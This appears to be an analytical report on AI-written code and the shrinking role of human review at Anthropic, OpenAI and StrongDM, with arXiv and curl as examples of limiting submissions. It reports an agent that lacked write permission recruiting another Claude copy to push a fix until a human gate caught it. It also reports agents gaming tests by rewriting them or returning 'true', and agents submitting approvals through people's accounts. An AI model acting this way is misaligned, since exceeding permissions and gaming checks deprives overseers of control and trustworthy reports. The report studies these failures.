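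When a rare harm would also be severe, a fixed rule is safer than a score. Meta's exclusions send the code they cover to a person however low its score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly keeps human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or affect people outside the organisation. Such rules send people many harmless items, so an organisation can use only a few of them.

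Mitchell and colleagues warn that reviewers who see only unusual cases may also lose the skills they need to judge them. The Gradient Institute suggests reserving a proportion of decisions for people to keep them in practice. Reviewing the random sample of unread changes could also give them this practice.

The priority formula also assumes that each item has its own chance of causing harm, but sometimes the harm comes from a combination of items. In Turan's example, an agent reads a secret, writes to a public file and then pushes the file to a shared server. Each action may be acceptable alone, but together they can publish the secret. Fin's size limit could have a similar weakness if an author splits a risky redesign into ten small changes that each pass separately.

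*DreamGuard* (2026) describes a safety system that scores an agent's whole run so far as well as its next action. It can hold a harmless-looking action if risk has built up over earlier steps. This addresses the right problem, but a person who has to decide on the held action needs to read the history too. If checking a single action takes one minute and checking a 50-step run takes 30, the reviewer goes from 60 decisions an hour to two. When several agents each carry out part of a harmful sequence, the reviewer has to piece it together from their separate logs.

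## Anthropic's own code: automated reviewers and less human time

Anthropic also sorts changes to its own code by risk, and AI reviewers read every pull request. The company uses Claude to write most of its software and to check it, and has a commercial interest in showing that this works. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that in November 2026 Anthropic launched a beta set of agents that review customers' pull requests.

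### How the volume grew

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure is based on lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

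Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the outside group Redwood Research, questioned that claim and put the average across the company nearer 50%.

By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. For review, the number of lines matters more than productivity, because a person or a tool has to check them regardless of their value.

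The number of changes then rose even faster. Anthropic (2026) gives an average of around 2,500 changes merged per day in May and more than 30,000 per day as of September. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart in more detail:

| Date in 2026 | Changes merged per day |
|---|---|
| January | about 1,000 on weekdays |
| Late May | about 3,000 on weekdays |
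| Mid-July | 6,000 to 8,000 on weekdays |
| Mid-August | over 10,000 |
| Early September | about 17,000 |
| September 9 | 30,401, the peak |

The 30,000 therefore seems to come from the busiest day, while the 2,500 is a monthly average. A new way of counting may also explain part of the rise. Between late May and mid-July, Anthropic replaced most pull requests with change requests in its own review system. If the new system encouraged smaller changes, the count would have gone up without any more code. But the switch was almost complete by mid-July, and the count then rose about fourfold to its September peak.

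At 10 minutes each, 17,000 changes a day would occupy about 354 full-time reviewers, and 30,000 would occupy the 625 calculated earlier. Anthropic instead now reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, according to Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. In June, Anthropic described human review as a new bottleneck. By October, it was naming source control, the system that stores and tracks versions of its code, as its biggest development bottleneck.

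### The path of one change

The Claude Code team keeps its work in repositories separate from the codebase where those 30,000 changes landed. *How the Claude Code team does code review*, by Wang, Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt (2026), describes the team's process. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code.

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to fix a bug in the desktop app. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, which flags suspicious code. A second agent then reads the change without having seen the work that led to it.

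After the pull request opens, automated tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Several agents review the code for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and only the bugs that pass the vote appear on the pull request, ranked by severity. A separate review checks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge.

A classifier decides whether each change needs zero, one or two human approvals. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a blog post by a developer who reviews code in a similar way, reports that some parts of the product always need human approval, including billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests. An agent's approval never counts as a person's.

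The most critical parts also have code owners, named people who must approve every change. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar gave the example of the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. By July, Claude was doing the whole review for some changes to the product's "outer layers". Wu said the team was working towards not needing people in the loop.

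An approved change enters a merge queue, where the tests run again on the latest shared code with the change applied. This can catch changes that work separately but fail together. New features start behind a flag, a switch that turns them on only for chosen users. Anthropic's employees try them first, then the public gets them in stages.

Under the team's rule, "You land it, you own it", an engineer who merges ("lands") an agent's work remains responsible for it. The author and the engineer on call watch for faults and can turn off the flag, write a fix or undo the change.

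Agents do much of the work between these steps too. On the Claude Code team, an agent commonly handles failed tests and reviewers' comments, according to Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026). Authors may return to find that the agent has already updated the pull request. This saves interruptions, but one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) adds that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The automated reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

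Customers can set similar rules through Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a check that reads a policy file in their repository. The file sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply, the check uses the strictest. The check reads the policy from the shared code, which should stop an agent from loosening the rules in the same pull request that needs approval.

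### The least human time

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved and no increase in reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so a change can meet the goal without a second person reading it.

To measure human time, the team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long it waits for them. For approvals, the team looks at both the median and the 95th percentile, which only one pull request in 20 exceeds. The median alone could be low even if a small group of changes took up most of the reviewers' day.

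Like Bartolucci and Vivo, Wang and two coauthors also count the time people spend fixing what bad code breaks. If a team saves review time by approving everything unread, that should show up in its reverts and incidents.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. With an exact doubling and a 40% drop, total reverts would still have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The lower share is encouraging because it would probably have risen if the team had simply stopped reviewing changes.

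The trend does not show that the new review process caused the improvement. Anthropic released several new models between June and September, so Claude may have written better code before review. The mix of work may also have changed. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 2% of them, or 20. It then merges 1,000 easy changes, such as small text edits, and reverts 0.4% of those, or 4. The overall share of changes reverted falls from 2% to 1.2%, a 40% drop, even though the team still reverts 2% of the original kind of work.

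*When code review starts looking like test infrastructure*, an anonymous commentary (claudenews, 2026), suggests that feature flags may absorb failures before they become obvious incidents. A team can limit the damage by turning off a faulty feature without reverting the change. Agents also make reverts less likely because they make it easier to write a quick fix than to undo the original work. Changes merged in September also had less time to go wrong than those merged in June.

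As with Meta's RADAR, a fairer test would be to send a random sample of the automatically cleared changes to human reviewers, then compare how much harm the sampled changes and the rest later caused.

The target also leaves out the cost of automated review. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, customers pay an average of $15 to $25 per review for the company's product. Ten minutes of review by a person paid $100 an hour costs about $17, so automated review is not obviously cheaper. It is attractive mainly because a company can buy more of it immediately. Clinton expects Anthropic's total bill to grow with the volume of code, even as the price of each review falls.

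### Harm that reverts and incidents miss

Reverts and incidents mostly capture faults that appear soon and that the team notices and can trace to a particular change. Gradual decline in code quality rarely meets all three conditions. For example, an agent might copy a price calculation into a fourth place in the code instead of reusing existing code. The copy works, so nobody reverts it. A year later, another agent updates three of the calculations but misses the fourth, and the team attributes the resulting error to that update instead of the earlier copying.

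Anthropic's evidence on this kind of quality is mostly opinion. In its June report, the company wrote that many staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human-written code in late 2025 and was now about equal, though not everyone agreed. A team could look for decay by tracking whether comparable changes take longer, or require edits to more files, from one year to the next.

Incident counts are also a weak guide to rare events. A team that averages four incidents a quarter would have eight or more in about one quarter in 20 by chance alone, so even a doubling would be hard to distinguish from bad luck. A disaster expected once in ten years has about a 2.5% chance of happening in any one quarter. If weaker review doubled that risk to about 5%, the team would still most likely have no disaster that quarter. A simple count also gives a ten-minute outage the same weight as a leak of customers'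 private data.

Some harm goes unrecorded because nobody reports it. A security hole may sit unused for years, and users can't complain about a slightly wrong figure if they don't know the right one. Anthropic does search for such faults, and Clinton describes simulated attacks, tests of rules such as "user A can never read user B's data", and rewards for outsiders who report security holes. These checks cover security better than they cover ordinary mistakes.

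Delays in discovering faults also make it harder to find the least human review time that does no harm. A team has to keep cutting review time until reverts or incidents begin to rise. If faults take six months to surface, the team will cut for six months past the safe point before it knows, and will release code that people would once have read first.

### Would the automated reviewer have caught past bugs?

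Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them if it had read every change before release.

All of these bugs had escaped the checks in use at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a real gain. But the test covers only the mistakes that got through. It says nothing about the mistakes that human reviewers used to stop, and a replacement for those reviewers would have to stop most of them too. An invented set of 100 bugs shows the difference:

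| | People catch | People miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer catches | 40 | 13 | 53 |
| Automated reviewer misses | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The automated reviewer catches 13 of the 40 bugs that people miss, or about a third. If it works alongside people, 27 bugs escape instead of 40, but if it replaces them, 47 escape. To match the human reviewers on its own, it would have to catch 47 of the 60 bugs they catch. Anthropic's result therefore supports adding the automated reviewer, but isn't enough to decide whether to remove the human ones.

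The one-third figure may also overstate the reviewer's ability. Clinton writes that Anthropic's review agents can look up information about past incidents. If they could do so during the retrospective test, they may have had hints about the bugs they were looking for. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test.

Since then, the Claude Code team has turned past incidents into a permanent test set. According to paddo, the team drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise its score on that set. This prevents old mistakes from returning, but a reviewer can get much better at recognising those incidents without improving as much on new ones.

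The team reduced human review gradually. Wu told Willison that people reviewed everything at first, and that it took more than six months before Claude could review some files alone. The team allowed this where the automated reviewer was catching 100% of the issues. The strength of this evidence depends on how many issues there were. By the 3/n rule, catching all of 30 known issues is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%, and the count would exclude any issues that neither people nor Claude noticed.

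Anthropic has better ways to measure what its AI reviewers miss than the fall in reverts. Clinton reports that new AI reviewers start in a trial mode in which a person must approve their comments. The security team tries to slip malicious changes past them, a form of planted-error test. People also recheck a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards risky changes. Clinton gives no catch rates from any of these checks.

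Clinton reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% as the agents began to write a proof for each finding. Requiring proof that a reported bug is real should reduce false alarms, but it doesn't reveal bugs that no agent reported.

### A codebase that nobody fully understands

Wang and two co-authors write that code review serves both to find faults and to spread knowledge of the code through the team. Osmani had earlier described this shared knowledge as a side effect of reading each other's changes. People lose it if machines do most of the reading.

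The Claude Code team accepts part of this loss. According to InfoQ, the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. The same anonymous commentator objects in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026) that people can get by without such a model most of the time but still sometimes need one. Claude can explain any part of the code on request. But if Claude wrote that part and misunderstands it, the explanation may contain the same mistake, and the person asking may no longer know enough to notice.

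Few people understood the whole of a large program even when their colleagues wrote every line. It matters more that somebody understands each important part well enough to take over when Claude is wrong. Code owners have that understanding of the product's core, as long as they keep reading the changes closely. There may not be anyone who understands the outer layers as well, and a faulty change there can still affect users.

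Anthropic shows signs of the problem. One employee quoted in the June report described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A single remark can't show how common the feeling is. The team could measure the problem by asking engineers every few months to diagnose, without Claude's help, a fault in code they own.

### When writer and reviewer share blind spots

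Adding reviewers reduces the miss rate most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same bug 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they miss exactly the same bugs, the figure remains 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between,

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each reviewer and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With m at 20% and ρ at 0.5, both reviewers miss 12%.

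Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose every copy of a model misses the same 10% of bugs, and each copy also misses one in nine of the rest at random. A single copy then misses 20% of bugs, and adding copies can't bring the combined miss rate below 10%.

| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
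| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

A company that assumed five reviewers missed bugs independently would expect them to let through about 3 bugs in 10,000, but with the shared blind spot they let through about 1,000.

The problem is worse when the same model also wrote the code. Suppose a first draft contains 100 bugs and Claude corrects the 80 it notices before submitting the change. Of the 20 that remain, 10 are in the blind spot. A second copy of Claude would miss all 10 of those and about one of the others, for a miss rate of about 56%. A company that had measured a 20% miss rate on human-written code would badly underestimate the share of bugs the reviewer misses here.

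Clinton argues that Anthropic's review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", because each has its own narrow task and separate information. This probably prevents some shared errors. An agent told to look only for security problems won't be distracted by style, and one that has not seen the author's reasoning is less likely to accept it. But paddo points out that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's published process is Claude. If Claude tends to misunderstand how a payment service behaves after a timeout, giving five copies different instructions may not help.

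Having the agents vote doesn't solve this either. In the team's process, agents vote only on bugs that another agent has already reported, so voting can remove false alarms but can't recover a bug that every agent missed. Voters may also reject a real bug. Auto mode's second stage similarly reduced false alarms but increased misses.

In 2026, paddo tested whether models repeat their own mistakes by replaying real code changes and grading the results with the tests from the original fix. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in all four of its runs, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. On another change, no model passed. The experiment covered only a few changes and measured how models write code rather than how they review it, but the results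 suggest that some errors are specific to one model and others are common to all of them.

The same developer also checked what other companies' models found in changes Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of the 51 such reviews between September 20 and October 27, the second model reported at least one bug that Claude checked and accepted as real. In 29, at least one of those bugs was serious. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timeout, and another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

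These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Some of the code changed between the two reviews, so Claude had not seen every bug. The comparison also doesn't include a second Claude review of the same changes, so it can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of reviewing the code again. The count may also be too low, because Claude had the final say on which bugs were real and may have failed to recognise some.

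People and models can overlook the same things too. In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous, so a human reviewer is not a fully independent check.

An AI reviewer from another company is still easy to add, but somebody has to sort its false alarms from its real findings. Willison has Claude and OpenAI's models look for flaws in each other's work and finds that these reviews can be short-sighted. Anthropic had the same experience when it built its new source control system. Its engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system in response to hypothetical concerns.

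Tests and gradual releases offer another kind of independence, because they show what the code does when it runs. Tests lose some of that independence if Claude also writes them. A model that misread the request may write a test that confirms the misreading, and both the test and the code will look correct.

Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that could diagnose failures but had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it contacted another copy of Claude over Slack, on its own initiative, and asked that copy to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that a company has to restrict what an agent can reach, including other agents, instead of relying on the agent's instructions.

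## Teams that merge code without human review

Anthropic still has people review its most critical code, but in February 2026, teams at OpenAI and at StrongDM, which sells access-control software, described merging changes without requiring human review. These teams make the strongest case for removing the requirement because both dropped it deliberately and built something to replace it.

### OpenAI: repair instead of review

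*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that started with an empty repository in August 2025 and had Codex write every line. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The product grew to about a million lines and had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers.

Engineers could review pull requests but didn't have to. An agent checked its own change, asked other agents to review it, revised it until they were satisfied, and often merged it itself. Few checks could block a merge, and when a test failed erratically, the team often reran it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

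Inspecting all the code would have taken the team much longer than cleaning it up afterwards. At the recommended Cisco pace of 400 to 500 lines an hour, inspecting a million lines takes 2,000 to 2,500 hours, which is most of the roughly 2,600 hours that three full-time engineers work in five months. The team at first spent every Friday removing poor code, which took the three engineers about 24 hours a week in total, compared with roughly 100 for inspection. Later, agents searched for violations of the team's written standards and proposed fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute. The comparison is rough, because reviewers could have skimmed some of the code and the Friday sessions dealt only with faults that somebody had noticed.

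According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), the team came to rely on these clean-ups when its third engineer joined and it began producing more than it could review. By June, output had reached 70 pull requests per engineer per week. This was probably closer to a fourfold increase, since Lopopolo's own post gives the starting figure as 3.5 a day, or about 17.5 a week. Tessl gives it as 3.5 a week, which would make the increase twentyfold. If the changes stayed the same size on average, inspecting one engineer's daily output would take 19 to 23 hours.

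People still checked the product at other points. In Latent Space's April interview, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that most human review happened after the merge, when engineers could read a sample of the code to see where the agents struggled. A person also decided when to prepare a release and had to approve a brief test of the app before it went to users. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the team's methods, adds that people reviewed complex plans before agents carried them out.

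The AI reviewers were more lenient than a strict human reviewer would be. At first, the agent that wrote a change acted on every comment, and some changes never settled. The team then told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging and let the writing agent postpone or reject comments. This probably let more errors through, but Lopopolo's post gives no defect or incident rate. Lopopolo acknowledges in the post that nobody yet knows whether a codebase written entirely by agents stays coherent over several years. In the interview, he cautioned that the team had started from scratch and was building a desktop app, not infrastructure that had to run almost continuously.

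OpenAI's next system, Symphony, has people do a quicker kind of review. Symphony assigns an agent to every open task, and "humans review the results", according to the announcement quoted in OODA Loop's *An open source spec for Codex orchestration*. Lopopolo told Latent Space that this review should take little effort. The engineer accepts or rejects the change, and after a rejection Symphony discards all the work and starts again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* reports that some teams merged 500% more pull requests in their first three weeks with the system. That figure measures output, not whether such quick reviews catch errors.

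### StrongDM: scenarios the agents cannot see

StrongDM's three-person AI team, founded in July 2025, adopted a stricter rule that people must neither write nor review the code, as the company's chief technology officer explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" can pass a narrow test, and an agent can rewrite a test stored alongside the code.

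The team replaced these tests with scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish. It often kept them outside the codebase, much as AI developers hold back some data from training to test a model. A model judges the results, because the software itself contains AI agents and may behave differently each time it runs. The team's measure, "satisfaction", is the share of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

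StrongDM's team had agents build working copies of Slack, Google Drive, the login service Okta and other products. It could then run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures too dangerous to cause on a live service. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1%. Reviewers who sampled 10 changes a day would need 300 days to do that many checks, while StrongDM could do them in an hour or so.

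Clean runs are evidence only about the situations the scenarios cover, and only if the judging model detects failures. Both limits matter for StrongDM, which was building software to manage users' permissions across connected services when Willison visited its team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) called security software the last thing one would expect a company to build from unreviewed AI code. A scenario can confirm that a new employee gets access to Slack, but a more dangerous fault may give access to a former employee, a case nobody thought to include in the scenarios. The copied services could also share the product's mistakes if, for example, agents misread Okta's documentation when writing both the product and the copy of Okta.

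Code that passes its tests may also still be unfit to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects judged 296 AI-written pull requests and would have rejected many that passed automated tests. Their reasons included broken functions, damage to other code and poor quality. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so a rejection didn't always indicate a serious fault. StrongDM's scenarios might catch the broken functions, but they would not reveal working code that will be hard to change later.

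The method is expensive too. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage has room for improvement. The same amount would buy ten hours of human review at $100 an hour, although the AI spending also covers writing the code. Willison calculated that this comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer and found the approach far less interesting at that price.

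McCarthy's essay gives no satisfaction scores or incident counts. StrongDM had already agreed in January to a takeover by another access-security company, Delinea (2026), which completed the purchase in March. The sale doesn't show how well the unreviewed code worked.

### When skipping review pays

Lopopolo's argument can be written as a comparison. A team saves money by skipping review if

p × q × H < R + D

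Here p is the chance that a change contains an error and q is the chance that a reviewer would catch it. H is the extra cost of an error that reaches the shared code, including its repair. R is the cost of the reviewer's time and D is the cost of the delay.

OpenAI's million lines of code, divided by its 1,500 pull requests, average about 670 lines per change. Inspecting a change of that size takes about 90 minutes, which costs $150 at $100 an hour. If the delay costs another $50, one change in five contains an error, and reviewers catch 60% of errors, then review costs $200 per change and catches an error in 12% of changes. Under these assumptions, review is worth doing only if each error it catches would have cost more than about $1,670.

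| What happens when an error escapes | Expected loss that review prevents | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| The team notices at once and repairs it for $500 | $60 | skip review |
| As above, but one change in 1,000 also destroys data worth $1 million | $660 | review |
| The team notices after 60 working days, each of which adds $50 to the cost | $420 | review |
| Customers lose $19,000 and the company loses $1,000 | $120 for the company, $2,400 for everyone | skip for the company, review for everyone |

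The dollar figures are invented, but the first row resembles OpenAI's situation. High output strengthens the case for skipping review, because agents can write a repair quickly, which lowers H, and each review holds up a longer queue, which raises D. This doesn't apply to irreversible harm, since the value of lost data doesn't depend on how fast the agents work.

The team may not learn from experience that such harm is possible. Even if one change in 1,000 causes a disaster, a project as large as OpenAI's has a 22% chance of finishing without one, and the team could then sincerely conclude that errors do little harm.

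Delay in finding an error has a similar effect. In the third row, skipping review is cheaper only if the team finds the error within about 23 working days. Lopopolo reports that Codex copies patterns already in the code, including poor ones, so an unnoticed mistake may spread to dozens of places within a few months. The cost could then grow faster than $50 a day.

In the last row, skipping review makes sense from the company's own point of view because its customers bear most of the loss. This is a practical concern with StrongDM, since a fault in its access-control software can expose its customers' systems and the data of people who have never heard of the company. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that this way of working upends how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.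 Liability could bring the company's interests closer to everyone else's by making it pay for more of the harm, but an injured customer would still have to discover the fault and trace it to the company.

A team can apply the comparison to each change separately, as Meta tries to do with its risk score. It can also change its review rule as the product grows. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, merges around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans for 20 to 30 agents and uses an automated check before each merge. Osmani considers this reasonable for someone with no large team and no old system to protect. It becomes dangerous when such a project gains users and its developers keep their old habits for a few months too long.

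### How common unreviewed merging is

Counts of unreviewed merges vary widely, mainly because researchers define review differently. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), from a site that tracks agents' public work, examined 230 merged agent pull requests from May 7 to June 5, 2026. All came from projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of the pull requests.

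Someone may still have read the code, because Amplifying counts a reviewer only if that person is not the pull request's author. When Claude Code works through a developer's account, GitHub lists the developer as the author, so the developer doesn't count as a reviewer even after reading every line. GitHub's Copilot agent has its own account, so the developer who assigned the task can count. This may partly explain why 78.3% of Copilot's pull requests had a human reviewer and only 33.3% of Claude Code's did. It can't be the whole explanation, because the agent Devin also has its own account and only 41.7% of its pull requests had a human reviewer.

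A later count, Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), found that 54.5% of 268 pull requests between mid-July and mid-August had no human reviewer. The increase may not reflect a general change in habits, because the later count added an agent called ZCode. Only 13.3% of ZCode's pull requests had a human reviewer, while the share for Claude Code rose to 44.4%. Both counts cover only public projects, and companies may behave differently in private ones.

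Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) found the opposite trend over an earlier period. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, they report that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. The share for human-written changes stayed at about 14%. Projects that skipped some reviews seemed to choose which ones, since they merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

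Unlike Amplifying, Agarwal and colleagues count a review by the person who ran the agent as human review. Averaged across projects over the whole period, 34.5% of agents' pull requests had no human review and another 40.1% were reviewed only by that person, so about three quarters had no independent human check. For errors that come from a misunderstood task, this combined share matters more than the 34.5%, because the person who wrote a vague instruction may not notice that the agent misread it.

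Automated reviewers further complicate the counts. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' pull requests had recorded reviews, but 58% of those had reviews only from AI, so about 30% of all the pull requests had any recorded human review. Even a recorded human approval may come from an agent. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) reports that 27% of merges at a financial-technology startup over two weeks had only approvals that agents had submitted through a person's account.

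The most widely repeated figure from private companies comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use and found a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without any review, human or AI. The increase is relative, so if 10% of merges had no review before, about 13% would now. If Faros counted pull requests rather than their share of all merges, the share rose by less than this, because merges per developer also rose by 16.2%.

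Faros sells software for measuring engineering work, and its report recommends the kind of monitoring it sells. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and merges per developer also rose, yet monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%. The measures may come from different groups of companies.

Agents working on their own opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros's data, so most of the unreviewed merges probably came from developers using AI tools. Osmani suggests that reviewers fell behind without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. These teams may have saved the same reviewing time as OpenAI and StrongDM without building the clean-up agents, release checks or hidden scenarios meant to make merging without review safe.

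## Limiting what reaches the reviewers: arXiv and curl

An organisation that wants to keep human review can restrict what people send to its reviewers. Two projects did this in 2026: arXiv, a website where researchers publish papers before peer review, and curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Both rely on small groups of people to check what strangers submit, and AI has made submissions much easier to produce.

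### arXiv's cap on submissions

arXiv's moderators are volunteer experts who look at each paper before it goes public. They check that it is in the right category, meets basic scholarly standards, contains original research and would interest others in the field. This is not peer review, so they don't try to establish that the results are correct.

Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of the cap, that monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The second doubling took two years, compared with eight for the first. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

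Since October 1, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month across all subjects. The cap counts rejected papers but not papers that a co-author submits, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on a social network for mathematicians. A limit of three active submissions at a time had existed since 2024. Because a rejection uses up half the month's allowance, authors have a reason to hold back weak papers.

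Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. Before AI, few people could write independent papers fast enough to cause trouble, and moderators dealt with them individually. arXiv doesn't yet know what a reasonable rate is for a researcher with AI tools, and wants time to work that out and improve its moderation. arXiv also presents the cap as a matter of fairness. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). Other authors' papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

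Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), most likely because the cap limits how many papers each person can submit but not how many people submit. Suppose 980 people submit one paper each and 20 submit ten each, for a total of 1,180. A cap of two cuts the total to 1,020, but a 16% increase in the number of submitters brings it back to about 1,180. Collaborations can also get around the cap by having different co-authors submit, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large ones to do. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them.

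The cap may have reduced submissions even though October set a record. Submissions had grown by an average of 2.8% a month over the previous two years. At that rate, and with one more day than September, October would have brought about 42,900 papers. The actual total was nearly 2% lower, but such a small difference in a single month could be due to chance or the academic calendar. The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap addresses Dietterich's complaint. If the cap works as he hopes, ordinary authors should wait less, even if the number of papers keeps growing.

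The cap also restricts researchers who are fast and careful. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare, when a scientist with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. An author who splits one study into several thin papers can combine them, which is what arXiv wants, but an author with three good, separate results in one month has to delay one, find a co-author to submit it, or publish it elsewhere.

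### curl's bug reports

In 2019, curl began paying people who reported vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), by curl's founder, Stenberg, reports that the programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. The share of reports that proved valid fell from more than 15% at first to below 5% in 2025, as people submitted AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist and the other reports got worse too.

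The team had seven members, some of whom had perhaps three hours a week for curl. In mid-2025 it was receiving about two reports a week, and three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Each report therefore took 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With 5% of reports valid, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability, compared with 10 to 80 hours at the earlier rate of 15%.

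Stenberg ended the rewards on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for invented reports. The project also left HackerOne, the platform that had hosted the programme. But money was probably only part of the problem, because other open-source projects that paid rewards had seen no similar rise in reports, according to HackerOne's figures.

Reports kept coming even though the project no longer paid for them. The project returned to HackerOne in March, and as of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of March 13, 2026, no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward. Seven reports arrived in one week in April (Stenberg's email of April 11, 2026). Eighteen arrived on one day in May, which Stenberg compared to two months' worth two years earlier (email of May 18, 2026). By late October, about ten were arriving each day (Stenberg's email of October 24, 2026).

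The quality of the reports improved greatly. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes an April post by Stenberg, says the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to about 15–16%. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

Ending the rewards probably had little to do with this. When someone asked what the project had done differently, the reply, apparently from Stenberg's account bagder, was "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, also described a flood of better reports, which curl's decision to end rewards can't explain.

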